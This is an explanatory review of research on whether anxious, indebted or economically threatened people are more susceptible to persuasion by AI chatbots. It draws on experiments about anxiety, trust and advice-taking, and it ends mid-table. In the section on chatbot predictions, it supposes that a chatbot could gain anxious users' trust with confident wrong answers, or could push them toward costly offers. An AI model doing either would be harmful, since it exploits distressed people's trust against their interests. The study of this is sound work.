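# Are economically threatened or anxious people more susceptible to AI persuasion?

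## What it would mean for AI persuasion to fall hardest on distressed people

AI persuasion is the use of conversational AI systems, such as ChatGPT, to change what people believe or do. A campaign can instruct a chatbot to argue for its candidate, a retailer can use one to sell products, and an ordinary assistant can talk a user into a decision while giving advice. Experiments have repeatedly shown that such conversations shift opinions. Researchers know much less about whose opinions shift most. A common worry is that AI persuasion mainly harms people who are already in trouble, such as those who are anxious, in debt, out of work or expecting to lose their jobs.

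It is plausible that AI persuasion affects distressed people most, and there is some indirect support for this, but almost nobody has tested it. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, suggest that fearmongering (exaggerating or inventing dangers) may work better on people prone to anxiety. They offer this as an illustration, without experimental evidence. *The Agony of Opacity* (2025), which is about chatbots in mental health support, cites earlier research suggesting that acute distress may make people readier to accept new information as fact and act on it as an instruction, particularly when it seems to come from an authority.

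*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared more and less vulnerable chatbot users, classified by loneliness, self-esteem, neuroticism, social health and number of current mental health conditions. The more vulnerable users did not report a significantly greater effect on their social lives (p = 0.40). But the trial measured self-reported social impact, not persuasion, and failure to find a difference is weak evidence that none exists.

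"Distressed" covers several conditions that need not occur together, and "vulnerable" can describe either someone whose views a message changes more or someone who loses more by changing their views.

### Anxiety, hardship and threat

State anxiety is a temporary feeling of worry and uncertainty, while trait anxiety is a lasting tendency to feel that way. Psychologists commonly measure both with the State–Trait Anxiety Inventory, a questionnaire with one 20-item scale for how a person feels right now and another for how they feel in general. Respondents score each item from 1 to 4, so each scale's total ranges from 20 to 80, as *Adapting the Number of Questions Based on Detected Psychological Distress* explains. *The talking heads attentional bias assessment task* used a six-item short form of the state scale, with statements such as "I am tense", to track changes in anxiety after people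 saw emotional material. A persuasion experiment could use the short form in the same way, before and after a chat.

A person's trait and state anxiety scores can differ. *Examining the potential of VR program Tilt Brush in reducing anxiety* describes trait anxiety as a disposition to see situations as threatening, which appears as state anxiety under stress. Someone with high trait anxiety may therefore be calm when nothing stressful is happening, while a normally placid person may be terrified when waiting for a biopsy result.

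Economic hardship is an objective lack of money or work. Researchers can use official records or survey answers to establish it from income, debts, missed bills or employment status. Economic threat is the perceived risk of losing income, work or status, whatever the person's present finances. The natural way to measure it is to ask people, for instance, how likely they think they are to lose their job in the next year. A well-paid translator who expects software to take over the work is under threat but not in hardship, while a pensioner on a small but secure income may be in hardship and fear no further loss. Anxiety is distinct from both, since people facing hardship or threat aren't necessarily anxious and many anxious people are rich.

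These conditions overlap in practice, since debt and insecure work worry people, but it is safer not to treat evidence about one as evidence about all. An experiment that frightens volunteers for ten minutes tests the effects of state anxiety and can't show how two years of unemployment affect someone's judgement. Below, "distressed people" is only shorthand for people in any of these conditions.

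### What counts as persuasion, and as being persuadable

Persuasion here means any deliberate attempt to change a belief or action through communication. Manipulation is persuasion that works by bypassing or weakening the person's ability to reason. In an example from El-Sayed and colleagues, a fitness coach persuades rationally by citing the proven health benefits of exercise and manipulates by shaming the client's body, possibly in the same session. The line is hard to draw in real conversations. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that researchers still disagree about how to separate harmful manipulation from legitimate influence. Some writers use "persuasion" only for giving people reasons that they can inspect and reject, as Simon (2026) does in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*.

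*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes process harm, which manipulation always does because it fails to respect the person's capacity to decide, from outcome harm, which it does only if it changes a belief or action in a way that goes against the person's interests. A customer who sees through a fake "last one in stock" notice has suffered only process harm.

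Susceptibility is how much the same persuasion attempt influences one person or group compared with another. If two neighbours hear the same doorstep pitch for solar panels and one warms to the idea much more than the other, that neighbour is more susceptible to the pitch. Exposure is how often a person encounters such attempts, so it is higher for a neighbour who is home all day and hears more pitches.

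Discernment is the ability to accept good arguments or advice and reject bad ones, as when a patient follows a doctor's prescription and ignores an advertisement for a miracle cure. It differs from low susceptibility, because a patient who rejects both is hard to persuade but shows no discernment.

A moderator is a characteristic that changes the size of an effect. Coffee keeps occasional drinkers awake longer than habitual ones, so habit moderates its effect on sleep. Similarly, if anxious people are more susceptible to AI persuasion, then anxiety moderates the effect of a persuasive conversation with an AI.

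Some researchers measure susceptibility by questionnaire. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants rated their agreement, from 1 to 7, with 30 statements about themselves from an existing susceptibility scale. Such a score records how persuadable people believe they are, which may differ from how much their views change. Similarly, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* that people's judgments of how persuasive a message is rarely match how much it changes minds.

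### How a trial measures persuasion

Randomized experiments provide the better measure. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), participants first rated their agreement with a policy position from 0 to 100. A computer then randomly assigned them to a text conversation with an AI or human persuader, or to a control chat with ChatGPT on a neutral topic. Afterwards they rated the position again.

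The experiments include a control chat because people often give a slightly different answer when asked the same question twice. Suppose both groups start at an average of 50, the persuaded group finishes at 58 and the control group at 53. The effect is the gap between the two final averages, 5 percentage points, which excludes the 3 points of drift seen in the control group. For scale, untrained members of the public who tried to persuade others in these experiments achieved 4.7 points. An effect of 5 points is an average shift, not the percentage of people who switched sides. Everyone may have moved by 5 points, or half the group may have moved by 10 and the rest not at all. These two cases differ considerably in how concentrated the persuasion is.

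To test for moderation, the researcher then estimates the effect separately for, say, anxious and calm participants, and compares the two. If the conversation shifts anxious people's opinions by 8 points and calm people's by 5, the difference in susceptibility is 3 points. Comparing the groups' final opinions would be a mistake, because anxious people may have held different opinions from the start.

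People who already agree with a position have little room to move further towards it on a rating scale. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI's lead over human persuaders was 8.7 points among people who began relatively opposed but 3.7 among those who began relatively favourable, and they warn that this lack of room may explain part of the difference. The comparison also measures only the AI's lead over humans. If both AI and human persuaders moved a group unusually far, the lead would be ordinary and the comparison would not reveal the group's susceptibility.

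The trial randomizes the conversation but not participants' anxiety. Anxious participants may also be younger or poorer than calm ones, and either could produce the 3-point difference. Researchers can avoid this problem for state anxiety by inducing it in a random half of the sample, but they can't ethically assign people to unemployment.

### Why susceptibility is only part of the risk

Even a perfect estimate of susceptibility would not settle who bears the harm. For any group, the total harm from persuasion is roughly

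size of the group × conversations per person × effect per conversation × harm per unit of change

and the group's share is its total divided by the total for everyone. Let *n* be the distressed fraction of the population, and let *e*, *s* and *h* be their exposure, susceptibility and harm per unit of change, each as a multiple of the figure for other people. Their share of the harm is then

*nesh* / (*nesh* + 1 − *n*).

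Suppose 20 people in a population of 100 are distressed. Each of them has two persuasive conversations a week, and each of the other 80 has one. Everyone is equally susceptible, so each conversation moves a person by 5 points. The distressed group then accounts for 20 × 2 × 5 = 200 points of change a week, and the rest account for 80 × 1 × 5 = 400. A fifth of the population therefore accounts for a third of the total change.

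Now suppose that each point of change does three times as much harm to a distressed person. A bad investment that only annoys someone with savings, for example, could easily make someone without savings miss rent. The distressed group's harm rises to 600 units, against 400 for everyone else, so the group bears 60% of the total even though its members are no easier to persuade.

| Distressed people (20% of the population), compared with others | Share of total change | Share of total harm |
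|---|---|---|
| No difference | 20% | 20% |
| Twice the exposure | 33% | 33% |
| Twice the exposure, three times the cost | 33% | 60% |
| The same, but half as susceptible | 20% | 43% |
| The same, but twice as susceptible | 50% | 75% |

In the fourth row, distressed people are considerably harder to persuade than everyone else but still bear more than double their proportionate share of the harm. For their share of the harm to fall to 20%, they would have to be only a sixth as susceptible as everyone else.

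The multiples of two and three are assumptions chosen for the arithmetic. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) lists financial struggles and emotional distress among the subjects that people raise with AI companions, so some distressed users do bring their problems to chatbots, but the list doesn't show how much more they talk to chatbots than other people do. The formula also treats every conversation as equally effective. If a second conversation in the week has only half the effect of the first, the shares in the third row fall to 27% of the change and 53% of the harm. The formula counts only outcome harm. Process harm depends on the number of manipulative attempts, whether or not they succeed, so if distressed people had double the exposure and the chatbot treated everyone equally, they would meet a third of the attempts.

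Research on mass persuasion gives good reason to take exposure seriously. Chen and colleagues, following the political scientist John Zaller, treat persuasion as two steps, in which a person must receive a message before they can accept it. They argue that most research on AI persuasion has studied only acceptance. *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* reports that widely seen content often reaches tens or hundreds of times more people than typical content, while even very persuasive messages are rarely tens of times more persuasive than average ones.

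Both works focus on mass audiences, and Simon also regards winning attention as the hard part of persuasion. That is surely true for a campaign that must pay to get strangers talking, but attention is much less of an obstacle when a worried person opens a chatbot to ask what to do about a debt.

Equal susceptibility is a reasonable but rough starting assumption. In *Persuasion in Parallel*, Coppock (2021) draws on many randomized experiments to argue that persuasive information moves different groups of Americans in the same direction and by about the same amount, even when their opinions are far apart. The groups he names are defined by age, education, party, race and sex, not by anxiety or hardship. The effects can also differ more than "about the same" suggests. In his opening example, an opinion piece for a flat tax moved Republicans in an online sample by 1.13 points on a seven-point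 scale and Democrats by 0.54. Coppock calls such differences mild, which is fair for his purpose of showing that arguments do not backfire. But in the calculation above, making distressed people twice as susceptible as others raises their share of the harm from 60% to 75%.

In *Notes on attention* (2025), Coppock expects people to differ far more in their attention than in their response to a message. If that holds for chatbots, exposure is the first thing to measure.

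### When being easier to persuade helps

A change of mind is often a gain, as when a chatbot talks someone out of a payday loan or into claiming a benefit they are owed. The arithmetic so far has treated every change of mind as a loss.

Suppose that one person moves 12 points towards whatever a chatbot argues and another moves 8, whether or not the claim is true. If four conversations in five argue for something true, the first person gains an average of 7.2 points of accuracy per conversation and the second gains 4.8. If only half do, neither gains on average, and if fewer than half do, the first person loses more than the second. Even when most conversations argue for something true, the first person can end up worse off, because a single false belief about a loan may do more damage than several true ones repair. Bengio and colleagues list whether AI systems are equally able to instil true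 and false beliefs as a gap in the evidence.

Tappin argues in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* that whether chatbots harm or benefit people also depends on what those people would have done otherwise. He describes experiments on crime rates and vaccine safety in which people who explored the topic with ChatGPT ended up with more accurate beliefs than people who looked nothing up, and about as accurate as those who searched the internet. The results were mixed when ChatGPT was compared with material written by experts. Turning to a chatbot may therefore leave someone worse off if they could have afforded a financial adviser, but better off if they would otherwise have had no advice.

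Tappin's clinical example is Therabot, a chatbot that experts tuned for mental health treatment. It reduced symptoms over four weeks in people with clinical-level depression, anxiety or eating disorders. Critics objected that the comparison group was on a waiting list, and that waiting may itself make symptoms worse. Tappin accepts the criticism but adds that human therapists are scarce, and that for some people the real alternative may be months of waiting.

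## Experiments on how anxious citizens seek information and choose whom to trust

In a typical political science experiment on anxiety and persuasion, researchers make some volunteers anxious about an epidemic or immigration, then see what those volunteers read, whom they trust and which policies they support. The experiments concern temporary anxiety, known as state anxiety, and none of them involves AI. They are relevant because a worried person who opens a chatbot is also looking for information and deciding whether to trust its source.

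### Affective intelligence theory

Much of this research responds to affective intelligence theory, which the political scientists George Marcus, Russell Neuman and Michael MacKuen set out in 2000. *Anxiety in Democratic Life*, the opening chapter of Albertson and Gadarian's book *Anxious Politics* (2015), describes it as a theory of two emotional systems. The dispositional system runs learned habits, using feedback on how well they work. The surveillance system produces anxiety when something new or threatening appears.

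Suppose a woman has voted for the same party for twenty years. As long as nothing alarms her, she pays little attention to the campaign and votes for that party again. Then she hears that its candidate wants to close the local hospital. She becomes anxious, and the anxiety interrupts her habit. She starts reading about the candidates, and her vote depends more on what she has read and less on party loyalty. If what she reads reassures her, she may well still vote for the same party.

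In this theory, anxiety moderates the effect of party loyalty on the vote. It makes people more willing to learn, which should make good arguments more persuasive, but not necessarily bad ones.

In experiments on campaign advertising, the political scientist Ted Brader varied the music and images to provoke different emotions. Albertson and Gadarian cite his experiments as evidence that anxiety can increase both learning and the scope for persuasion. If a soundtrack is enough to make viewers anxious, a campaign can exploit their anxiety without giving them any new reason for it.

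### Does anxiety change votes, or do votes explain anxiety?

The claim about voting is the most disputed part of the theory. *The anxious and ambivalent partisan* lists several ways a survey could find that voters who feel anxious about a candidate rely less on party loyalty, even if anxiety doesn't interrupt any habit. Anxiety might simply lower support for that candidate. People who already dislike a candidate might say that the candidate worries them, as Jonathan Ladd and Gabriel Lenz suggested in 2008. Or people with mixed feelings about their own party might both report more anxiety and follow the party less.

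If people report anxiety mainly to justify a choice they have already made, frightening them would not make them more open to persuasion.

Brader (2011), in *The Political Relevance of Emotions*, replied that Ladd and Lenz took too narrow a view of both the theory and the evidence, and that their reanalysis of survey data could not support their conclusions even if accepted. Experiments are a better way to resolve the dispute, because a researcher who creates the anxiety knows that it came first. *The anxious and ambivalent partisan* uses incidental anxiety, which comes from a source unrelated to the political choice, so dislike of the candidate can't have caused it.

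Most of the experiments below measured reading, trust and policy support instead of votes. They can show that anxiety changes political behaviour, but they do not answer Ladd and Lenz's narrower question about vote choice. Panagopoulos and Wang (2025) say that researchers' understanding of the relative effects of emotion and reason on voting is still limited.

### How to make people anxious in an experiment

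*Anxious Politics* contains seven studies on public health, immigration, terrorism and climate change. Albertson and Gadarian note in *Did that Scare You?* that researchers can't give people a "political anxiety pill" and a placebo, so they used three other ways to make participants anxious.

The simplest way to make participants anxious is thought listing. The anxious group listed everything that came to mind in answer to the question "When you think about immigration, what makes you worried?", while the control group listed their thoughts about immigration. This method suits people with very different fears, because each person supplies their own. However, some people in the anxious group can't think of a worry and some in the control group worry anyway, which reduces the difference between the groups.

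The researchers also used news stories, which took more preparation. For a study of epidemics, they asked students how serious and how frightening nine little-known diseases seemed. They then wrote six stories about the three most frightening diseases and tested them online with 360 people, varying whether the outbreak was current or past, in the United States or Canada, and among humans or cows. The largest difference in anxiety was between the stories about a current and a past smallpox outbreak.

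Their third method, which they describe in The Monkey Cage's *An Anxious August for Immigration Reform* (2013), was an anti-immigration advertisement modelled on those of Pete Wilson, a former governor of California. Every participant heard the same message about jobs, crime and public services. One version added threatening images and frightening music, while the other had neutral images and no music. The threatening version made people more anxious, as the researchers had expected.

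None of these methods produces only anxiety. The immigration advertisements also caused some anger, and the smallpox story caused some sadness. Albertson and Gadarian measured several emotions and estimated how much of each effect anxiety accounted for. In the thought-listing study, assistants who did not know the hypotheses rated each list for anxiety, anger and enthusiasm. They also counted the words, as a rough check on whether the anxious group had simply thought harder about immigration.

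The larger limitation is that the researchers took all their measurements soon after inducing the anxiety and did not contact participants again. In the book's last chapter, *Anxiety and Democratic Citizenship*, they ask but do not answer whether people reminded daily of an economic crisis would stay vigilant or stop paying attention.

### Anxious people look for more information, especially about threats

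*Anxiety, Immigration, and the Search for Information* describes an experiment that made some participants anxious about immigration, then let all of them look for more information on a website. As the theory predicts, anxious people chose more stories about immigration than the control group. But they were particularly drawn to threatening ones, such as stories linking immigrants to crime or undeserved benefits. They were also more likely to remember these stories and agree with them.

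Gadarian gives a more everyday example in the Niskanen Center's *How Anxiety and Crises Change Our Political Behavior* (2020), an interview with both authors. Someone with a headache who looks up the symptoms on a medical website to ease their anxiety can easily become convinced they have a brain tumour, and end up more anxious.

Party loyalty still mattered. Anxious Democrats and anxious Republicans were equally likely to read the threatening stories, but only the Republicans became more likely to remember them and agree with them. Albertson and Gadarian treat this as a departure from affective intelligence theory, which predicts that anxiety weakens the influence of party at each stage. They suggest that the effect of anxiety may have worn off quickly, or that remembering and agreeing are more complicated than choosing what to read.

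Researchers disagree about how widely anxious people search for information. The University of Michigan's *People seek balanced political information to defend their positions* (2009) reports a study led by Nicholas Valentino in which anxious people looked at a balance of viewpoints if they expected to have to defend their own in a debate. Those who had no such use for balanced information looked only at what came from their favourite candidate.

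The most encouraging evidence comes from Russia during the Covid-19 pandemic. Pop-Eleches, Robertson and Rosenfeld, in *Anxiety and Information Seeking in an Autocracy*, combined an online survey of 1,250 people in late 2020 with a nationally representative face-to-face survey about a year later. The second survey included an experiment that raised some people's anxiety without telling them anything new about the virus. Participants could then ask for Covid articles from different parts of the Russian media, so the researchers recorded actual choices rather than self-reported habits. Anxiety led people to seek more information and to use unfamiliar sources. Government supporters became more willing to read independent media, and opponents to read state media.

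These results are reasonably consistent if anxious people look for whatever information seems useful. A virus threatens people whatever their politics, so someone who wants to avoid catching it has good reason to check more than one source. An American who is worried about immigration but can do nothing about it except form an opinion has less reason to check several. This is only an interpretation, because the studies also differ in country, topic and method.

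### Trust rose for those who could help

Trust can also relieve anxiety, because people can stop monitoring a danger once they believe someone competent is handling it. Albertson and Gadarian (2015), in *Don't Worry, Be Trusting?*, add that distress makes people less confident in their own preferences and relying on others more attractive. They expected anxious people to be selective about whom they relied on, and two experiments on disease support this.

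They describe both in an article for Good Authority, a political science website. In 2011 a representative sample of 600 Americans read a news story about a fictional smallpox outbreak in Cleveland. For some the outbreak was happening now, and for others it had happened 25 years earlier. Participants then rated their trust in more than a dozen people and organizations on a four-point scale. Readers of the current story were more likely to express high trust in three health bodies:

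- the Centers for Disease Control, by 12 percentage points
- the Department of Health and Human Services, by 10 points
- the Food and Drug Administration, by 9 points.

Their trust in the tax authority and the president did not change. The outbreak also did not increase their trust in Oprah Winfrey, who was on the list too.

The other experiment, in 2010, asked 156 students at the University of Texas about the H1N1 flu, which was then a recent scare. Half wrote about what worried them about the flu, and half wrote their thoughts about it. The worried students were more confident that the federal government could handle the threat, but no more confident that President Obama could. On the way out, each student could take a bottle of hand sanitizer or a pen of about the same value. The worried students were slightly more likely to take the sanitizer, though the difference was significant only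 at the lenient 10% level.

The smallpox figures are the clearest in this literature, but anxiety may not fully explain them. Reading about a current outbreak makes people anxious, but it also gives them reason to think the health agencies have an urgent job to do, which might raise trust even among calm readers. The flu study avoids this problem because both groups were thinking about the same disease at the same time, but it was small and used only students. Both studies also measured trust before any of these organizations gave advice, so they don't show whether anxious people would have followed it.

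The pattern was more partisan for immigration. Anxious participants from both parties trusted the Republican Party more than calm participants did. Albertson and Gadarian attribute this to issue ownership, voters' tendency to regard one party as better at handling a particular problem. Americans at the time generally considered Republicans better on immigration. Albertson stresses in the Niskanen Center interview that anxious Democrats did not come to trust Republicans more than their own party. Anxiety could also reduce trust in people who seemed responsible for the problem. Anxious Republicans, for example, trusted President Obama and the Democratic Party less than calm Republicans did.

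In all these cases, people trusted whoever seemed able to help with the threat, and they could misjudge who that was. Albertson and Gadarian give the example of parents anxious about autism who trusted Andrew Wakefield, a doctor whose study linked a childhood vaccine to the condition. Other researchers later debunked the study.

### Protective policies, and resistance to obvious persuasion

Anxious people also supported policies that promised protection, even if they restricted liberty somewhat. Those who read about the current smallpox outbreak were more willing to require quarantine and confiscate property. Both Democrats and Republicans who were worried about climate change were more supportive of Democratic proposals such as stricter fuel-efficiency standards.

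The climate result is weaker evidence because the researchers measured worries people already had. Ladd and Lenz's objection could apply again, since people may report more worry because they favour climate regulation.

The results on immigration policy depended on the source of the anxiety. When Democrats listed their own worries, their views on immigration moved closer to those of anxious Republicans than to those of calm Democrats. When a threatening advertisement caused the anxiety, Democrats' support for restricting immigration did not rise. Gadarian and Albertson (2016), in *Anxious Politics*, a short article named after the book, conclude that people use their existing beliefs to resist appeals to anxiety they see as manipulative; worries that people come up with themselves don't prompt this resistance.

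This explanation is plausible, but the studies differed in more than how obvious the persuasion was. The thought-listing study dates from 2007 and the advertisement studies from 2011. The advertisement listed a conservative campaign's fears, while the thought-listing task let Democrats list their own. A better test would be a single experiment that randomly gave people the same frightening claims as either an advertisement or neutral information.

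### When anxiety lowers trust

In *The Influence of Emotion on Trust* (2016), Myers and Tingley reached almost the opposite conclusion about trust. They used the trust game, in which one player receives money and decides how much to send to a second player. The experimenter multiplies the amount sent, and the second player decides how much to return, so sending more shows more trust. Negative emotions reduced trust only when they made people feel less certain about their situation. Anxiety did this and lowered trust, while anger and guilt, which leave people feeling more certain, had no apparent effect.

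This result depends heavily on the analysis. Methods of inducing anxiety tend to change other emotions too, so Myers and Tingley used causal mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through one emotion. They report that without it, anxiety would have seemed to increase trust. The method assumes that nothing left out of the analysis affects both how anxious a person becomes and how much they trust others, but a timid temperament could easily affect both.

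That weakens Myers and Tingley's finding, but Albertson and Gadarian can't dismiss it on those grounds, because they rely on the same kind of analysis to attribute their own results to anxiety. They recommend testing the materials extensively beforehand, but their main defence is to induce an emotion in several ways. They reason that each method has different side effects. If writing down worries and reading a news story both increase trust in experts, a side effect of either method is less likely to be the explanation.

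The two sets of findings are compatible if anxious people base their trust on who can help them. In a trust game, the other player is a stranger who can do nothing about the cause of the first player's anxiety and may keep the money. A health agency can at least do something about smallpox. Uncertainty might then make people both warier of strangers and more reliant on experts. Confirming this would take an experiment that offered both choices to the same anxious people.

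### Anger and disgust work differently

Albertson and Gadarian distinguish anxiety from other unpleasant emotions by how people interpret their situation. Anxious people see a threat that is uncertain and outside their control. Angry people are fairly sure what is in their way and whom to blame. Disgusted people are reacting to something contaminating, such as rotten food, and want to get away from it.

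Valentino, Hutchings and colleagues (2008), in *Is a Worried Citizen a Good Citizen?*, expected anger and anxiety to have very different effects on learning about politics, because more information can resolve uncertainty but offers less to someone who already knows whom to blame. A French study of right-wing voters in the 2014 European election, summarized by Heterodox Academy, began from a similar contrast. The researchers expected fear to loosen people's attachment to customary practices, and anger to have the most effect on those most attached to the threatened norms. Findings about people who are angry at a bank may therefore not apply to people who are afraid of it, even if both groups would describe themselves as upset about money.

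Clifford and Jerit (2018), in *Disgust, Anxiety, and Political Learning in the Face of Threat*, gave 1,000 American adults a news story about an invented virus. The symptoms were either headaches and joint pain or, to provoke more disgust, boils and bloody diarrhoea. The researchers separately varied how easily the virus spread and how well its victims recovered, to make people more or less anxious. Readers could then ask to be sent more information, and 27% did.

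The more alarming version increased these requests only when the symptoms were not disgusting. Among people who read it, disgusting symptoms reduced requests by 10 percentage points. Disgust also narrowed what people remembered. They were more likely to recall both of the story's main symptoms when they were disgusting (70% versus 61%), but less likely to recall fatigue, an ordinary symptom that appeared in every version (69% versus 78%). Anxiety had no detectable effect on memory for any of the facts.

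Clifford and Jerit interpret the anxiety results cautiously because the alarming version did not significantly increase reported anxiety in the main study, although it had in a pretest. Their second experiment tested disgust alone. They gave 748 students in Houston an alarming article about dengue fever, a real disease that could spread locally, and added disgusting photographs for half of them. The photographs reduced sign-ups for information about a campus event from 20% to 14%, and requests to read more on the spot from 22% to 16%. They did not affect how likely students said they were to look up dengue later.

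### What these findings predict for a chatbot

The political experiments suggest what might happen when a frightened person asks a chatbot for help with the thing they fear, such as a lump in the neck or a letter from a debt collector. But none of the researchers studied that setting.

Anxious people will probably consult a chatbot more, which would expose them to more of its claims. They will probably also tend to ask about the worst possibilities and be drawn to the alarming parts of the answers. Unlike a news website, a chatbot can give a tailored answer to each alarming question, so a long conversation could become steadily more frightening even if nobody intends to manipulate the user. People who find the subject disgusting may avoid asking at all.

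Anxiety should increase trust in a chatbot only where it seems able to help. Someone who is anxious about debt should become more willing to trust it about repayment plans, but not about an election. They should be especially receptive to advice that promises safety, even when it is expensive, such as paying a company to take over their debts. The chatbot's apparent competence should matter more than its real competence, as Wakefield's did for the parents who trusted him.

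People will probably also be less resistant to an assistant they chose to consult than to an advertisement, because the assistant does not seem to be trying to persuade them. If it started openly promoting a product, some of that resistance would probably return.

The trust-game results suggest a more tentative prediction, that anxious people may trust a chatbot less when its answer leaves them more uncertain, even if uncertainty is the honest answer. A chatbot could then earn more of their trust with a confident wrong answer than with a careful correct one.

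To test the central prediction, researchers could make a random half of participants anxious about a problem, then measure how much everyone trusts the same chatbot on that problem and on an unrelated one. If the anxious participants trusted it more than the others did on both problems, or on neither, the selective trust that Albertson and Gadarian found in politics would not carry over to chatbots.

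## Tests of whether anxiety makes people easier to persuade

People can seek more information and trust a health agency more without changing their minds. Very few researchers have compared how much anxious and calm people change their minds when their views are challenged in the same way.

Alessandro Nai and his colleagues challenged people's opinions on climate policy and found that anxious people were easier to persuade, although a follow-up could not clearly confirm this. Francesca Gino, Alison Wood Brooks and Maurice Schweitzer reported the most striking results, from eight experiments in which anxious people relied heavily on advice, even when it was bad. But Harvard later concluded that Gino had committed research misconduct in other work, and her co-authors don't have the data to check these eight experiments.

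### Arguing with people about climate policy

In *Anxiety, Sophistication, and Resistance to Persuasion*, Nai, Schemeil and Marie (2017) asked a representative sample of 604 people whether they supported reducing economic activity to limit global warming. Each person then read arguments against their answer. For example, a supporter might read about lost jobs, and an opponent about the cost of floods.

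Anxious people resisted these arguments less. Political sophistication, roughly how well someone understands politics, helped people who were calm to resist them, but it helped anxious people less. The combined effect of anxiety and sophistication also varied with people's ideology.

Affective intelligence theory treats anxiety as an interruption of political habits. It roughly predicts that, of two people who follow climate policy closely and oppose a slowdown, the calm one will answer the case for a slowdown with objections she has used for years, while the anxious one will be readier to set the same objections aside. This needn't be a bad thing, because some of those objections may be wrong.

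The researchers call their design quasi-experimental. They chose the arguments but measured people's anxiety instead of inducing it, so some other difference between anxious and calm respondents, such as strength of conviction, could explain the result. Causation could also run the other way, if people feel anxious about an issue because they are unsure what they think of it.

Tailoring the arguments to oppose each person's view can also make it hard to separate the effect of anxiety from the quality of the arguments. People who worry about the climate mostly support climate policy, so they would mostly read the case against it, while calmer people would more often read the case for it. If the case against were better written, anxious people would look easier to persuade even if they weren't.

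### The follow-up found a weaker link

In *A Persuadable Type?*, Nai, Schemeil and Valli (2023) used a similar design with 1,199 Americans recruited online in November 2018. They mainly studied personality, but because of the earlier result, they also asked participants how anxious each issue made them feel.

Respondents rated their support for an economic slowdown from 0 to 10. They read a counterargument, supposedly from a bipartisan expert report, and rated how reasonable it was from 0 to 4. Then they gave their opinion again. They did the same for free trade.

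On each issue about 43% of people moved towards the counterargument, nearly half did not move, and 8% or 9% moved away from it. No comparison group answered twice without reading an argument, so some of this movement is probably random. If random changes are equally common in both directions, a similar 8% or 9% probably moved towards the counterargument by chance.

The study's appendix, *The persuadable mind*, reports that each extra point of anxiety about climate change, on a scale from 0 to 4, went with a rating 0.15 points higher for the climate counterargument. The figure for trade was 0.03, which is indistinguishable from zero. Anxiety was not significantly associated with how far people's opinions moved on either issue.

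That last result understates any effect anxiety has by making arguments seem more reasonable, because the analysis compared anxious and calm people who found the argument equally reasonable. On climate, people who rated the argument one point more reasonable moved about 49% further. A rough calculation suggests that this effect alone would make the most anxious people move about 27% further than the least anxious on climate, but only about 4% further on trade. The calculation assumes that anxiety causes higher ratings and that higher ratings cause people to change their minds. Among people who gave the same rating, anxiety was also associated with more movement on both issues, but these estimates are too uncertain to be strong evidence.

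The appendix also suggests that tailoring the arguments made it harder to compare anxious and calm people. Anxiety about climate change had a correlation of 0.41 with support for a slowdown, so the two groups often read opposite arguments. Nai and colleagues adjusted for initial opinion and party, but no adjustment can fully make up for giving people different texts.

The closest measure to trait anxiety is emotional stability, a personality trait on which anxious and nervous people score low. It was not consistently related to persuasion. People who scored lower rated the trade counterargument slightly more favourably, although the researchers had expected the opposite. Each respondent answered only two questions about this trait, so the researchers could easily have missed a modest effect.

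### Eight experiments on anxiety and advice

In *Anxiety, Advice, and the Ability to Discern*, Gino, Brooks and Schweitzer (2012) avoided the main weakness of the climate studies by randomly choosing which participants to make anxious. The anxiety was also incidental, meaning that it had nothing to do with the task. Brooks's doctoral dissertation, *Worry at Work* (2013), reprints the paper in full.

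In Experiment 1, 102 students guessed the weights of three strangers from photographs, earning $1 for each guess within ten pounds. Some then watched a mountain-climbing accident from the film *Vertical Limit*, while the others watched a documentary about fish. The researchers told both groups that the video belonged to a separate study. After answering questions about their self-confidence, the students could ask to see another participant's guesses before estimating the weights again. 90% of the anxious students asked for this advice, compared with 72% of the calm ones.

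The researchers measured how much people used advice with a standard formula:

weight of advice = (final guess − first guess) / (advice − first guess)

Suppose a student first guesses 150 pounds and the advice is 170. If she stays at 150, the weight on the advice is 0. If she moves to 160, it is 0.5, and if she moves to 170, it is 1. Among students who had asked for advice, the average weight was 0.55 for anxious students and 0.39 for calm ones.

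Anxiety probably helped here, because the advice was always within 5% of the true weight. People tend to undervalue advice. *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?* explains that averaging one's own estimate with someone else's is often the best strategy, which means giving the advice a weight of 0.5. The anxious students came closer to 0.5 than the calm ones.

Experiment 2 added a group who watched a man being treated unfairly, which made them angry. Angry students became more confident and took less advice than calm ones, so unpleasant feelings in general can't explain the effect of anxiety. Experiment 3 used a maths problem that nobody in a pilot study had solved in the three minutes allowed. Students read a note with another person's answer, then worked on the problem while listening to either the theme from *Psycho*, to make them anxious, or Handel's *Water Music*, to keep them calm. Of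 the anxious students, 68% gave the answer in the note, compared with 41% of the calm ones.

### Why anxiety might make people rely on advice

Gino and colleagues' explanation is that anxiety lowers self-confidence. Anxious people feel uncertain and not in control, so they trust their own estimates less. They also find a wider range of answers plausible, so a bad answer no longer looks obviously wrong.

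Anxiety might instead work by distracting people. To compare these explanations, researchers had 122 people guess the value of coins in jars (Experiment 4). Some wrote an essay about a time they had felt very anxious, and others wrote about a typical evening. Everyone then did a Stroop task, which involves naming the colour a word is printed in even when the word names a different colour. Anxious participants had more trouble with the mismatched words and reported less confidence. They gave advice a weight of 0.61, compared with 0.36 for calm participants. Lower confidence statistically accounted for much of this difference, but poor performance on the Stroop task did not.

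That analysis has the same weakness as Myers and Tingley's work on the trust game, because the researchers randomized anxiety but not confidence.

### Good advice and bad advice

The remaining experiments tested discernment, again with jars of coins. In Experiment 5a, 103 adults judged another person's estimates. The good estimates came from the average guess in a pilot study, and the bad ones were two standard deviations higher. In Experiment 5c, 118 students learned that their adviser had been accurate either 80% or 50% of the time, although the estimates were the same in both cases. In Experiment 6, some of the 139 students learned that their adviser would earn more if they overestimated the jar's value.

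| Measure | Calm, better source | Calm, worse source | Anxious, better source | Anxious, worse source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
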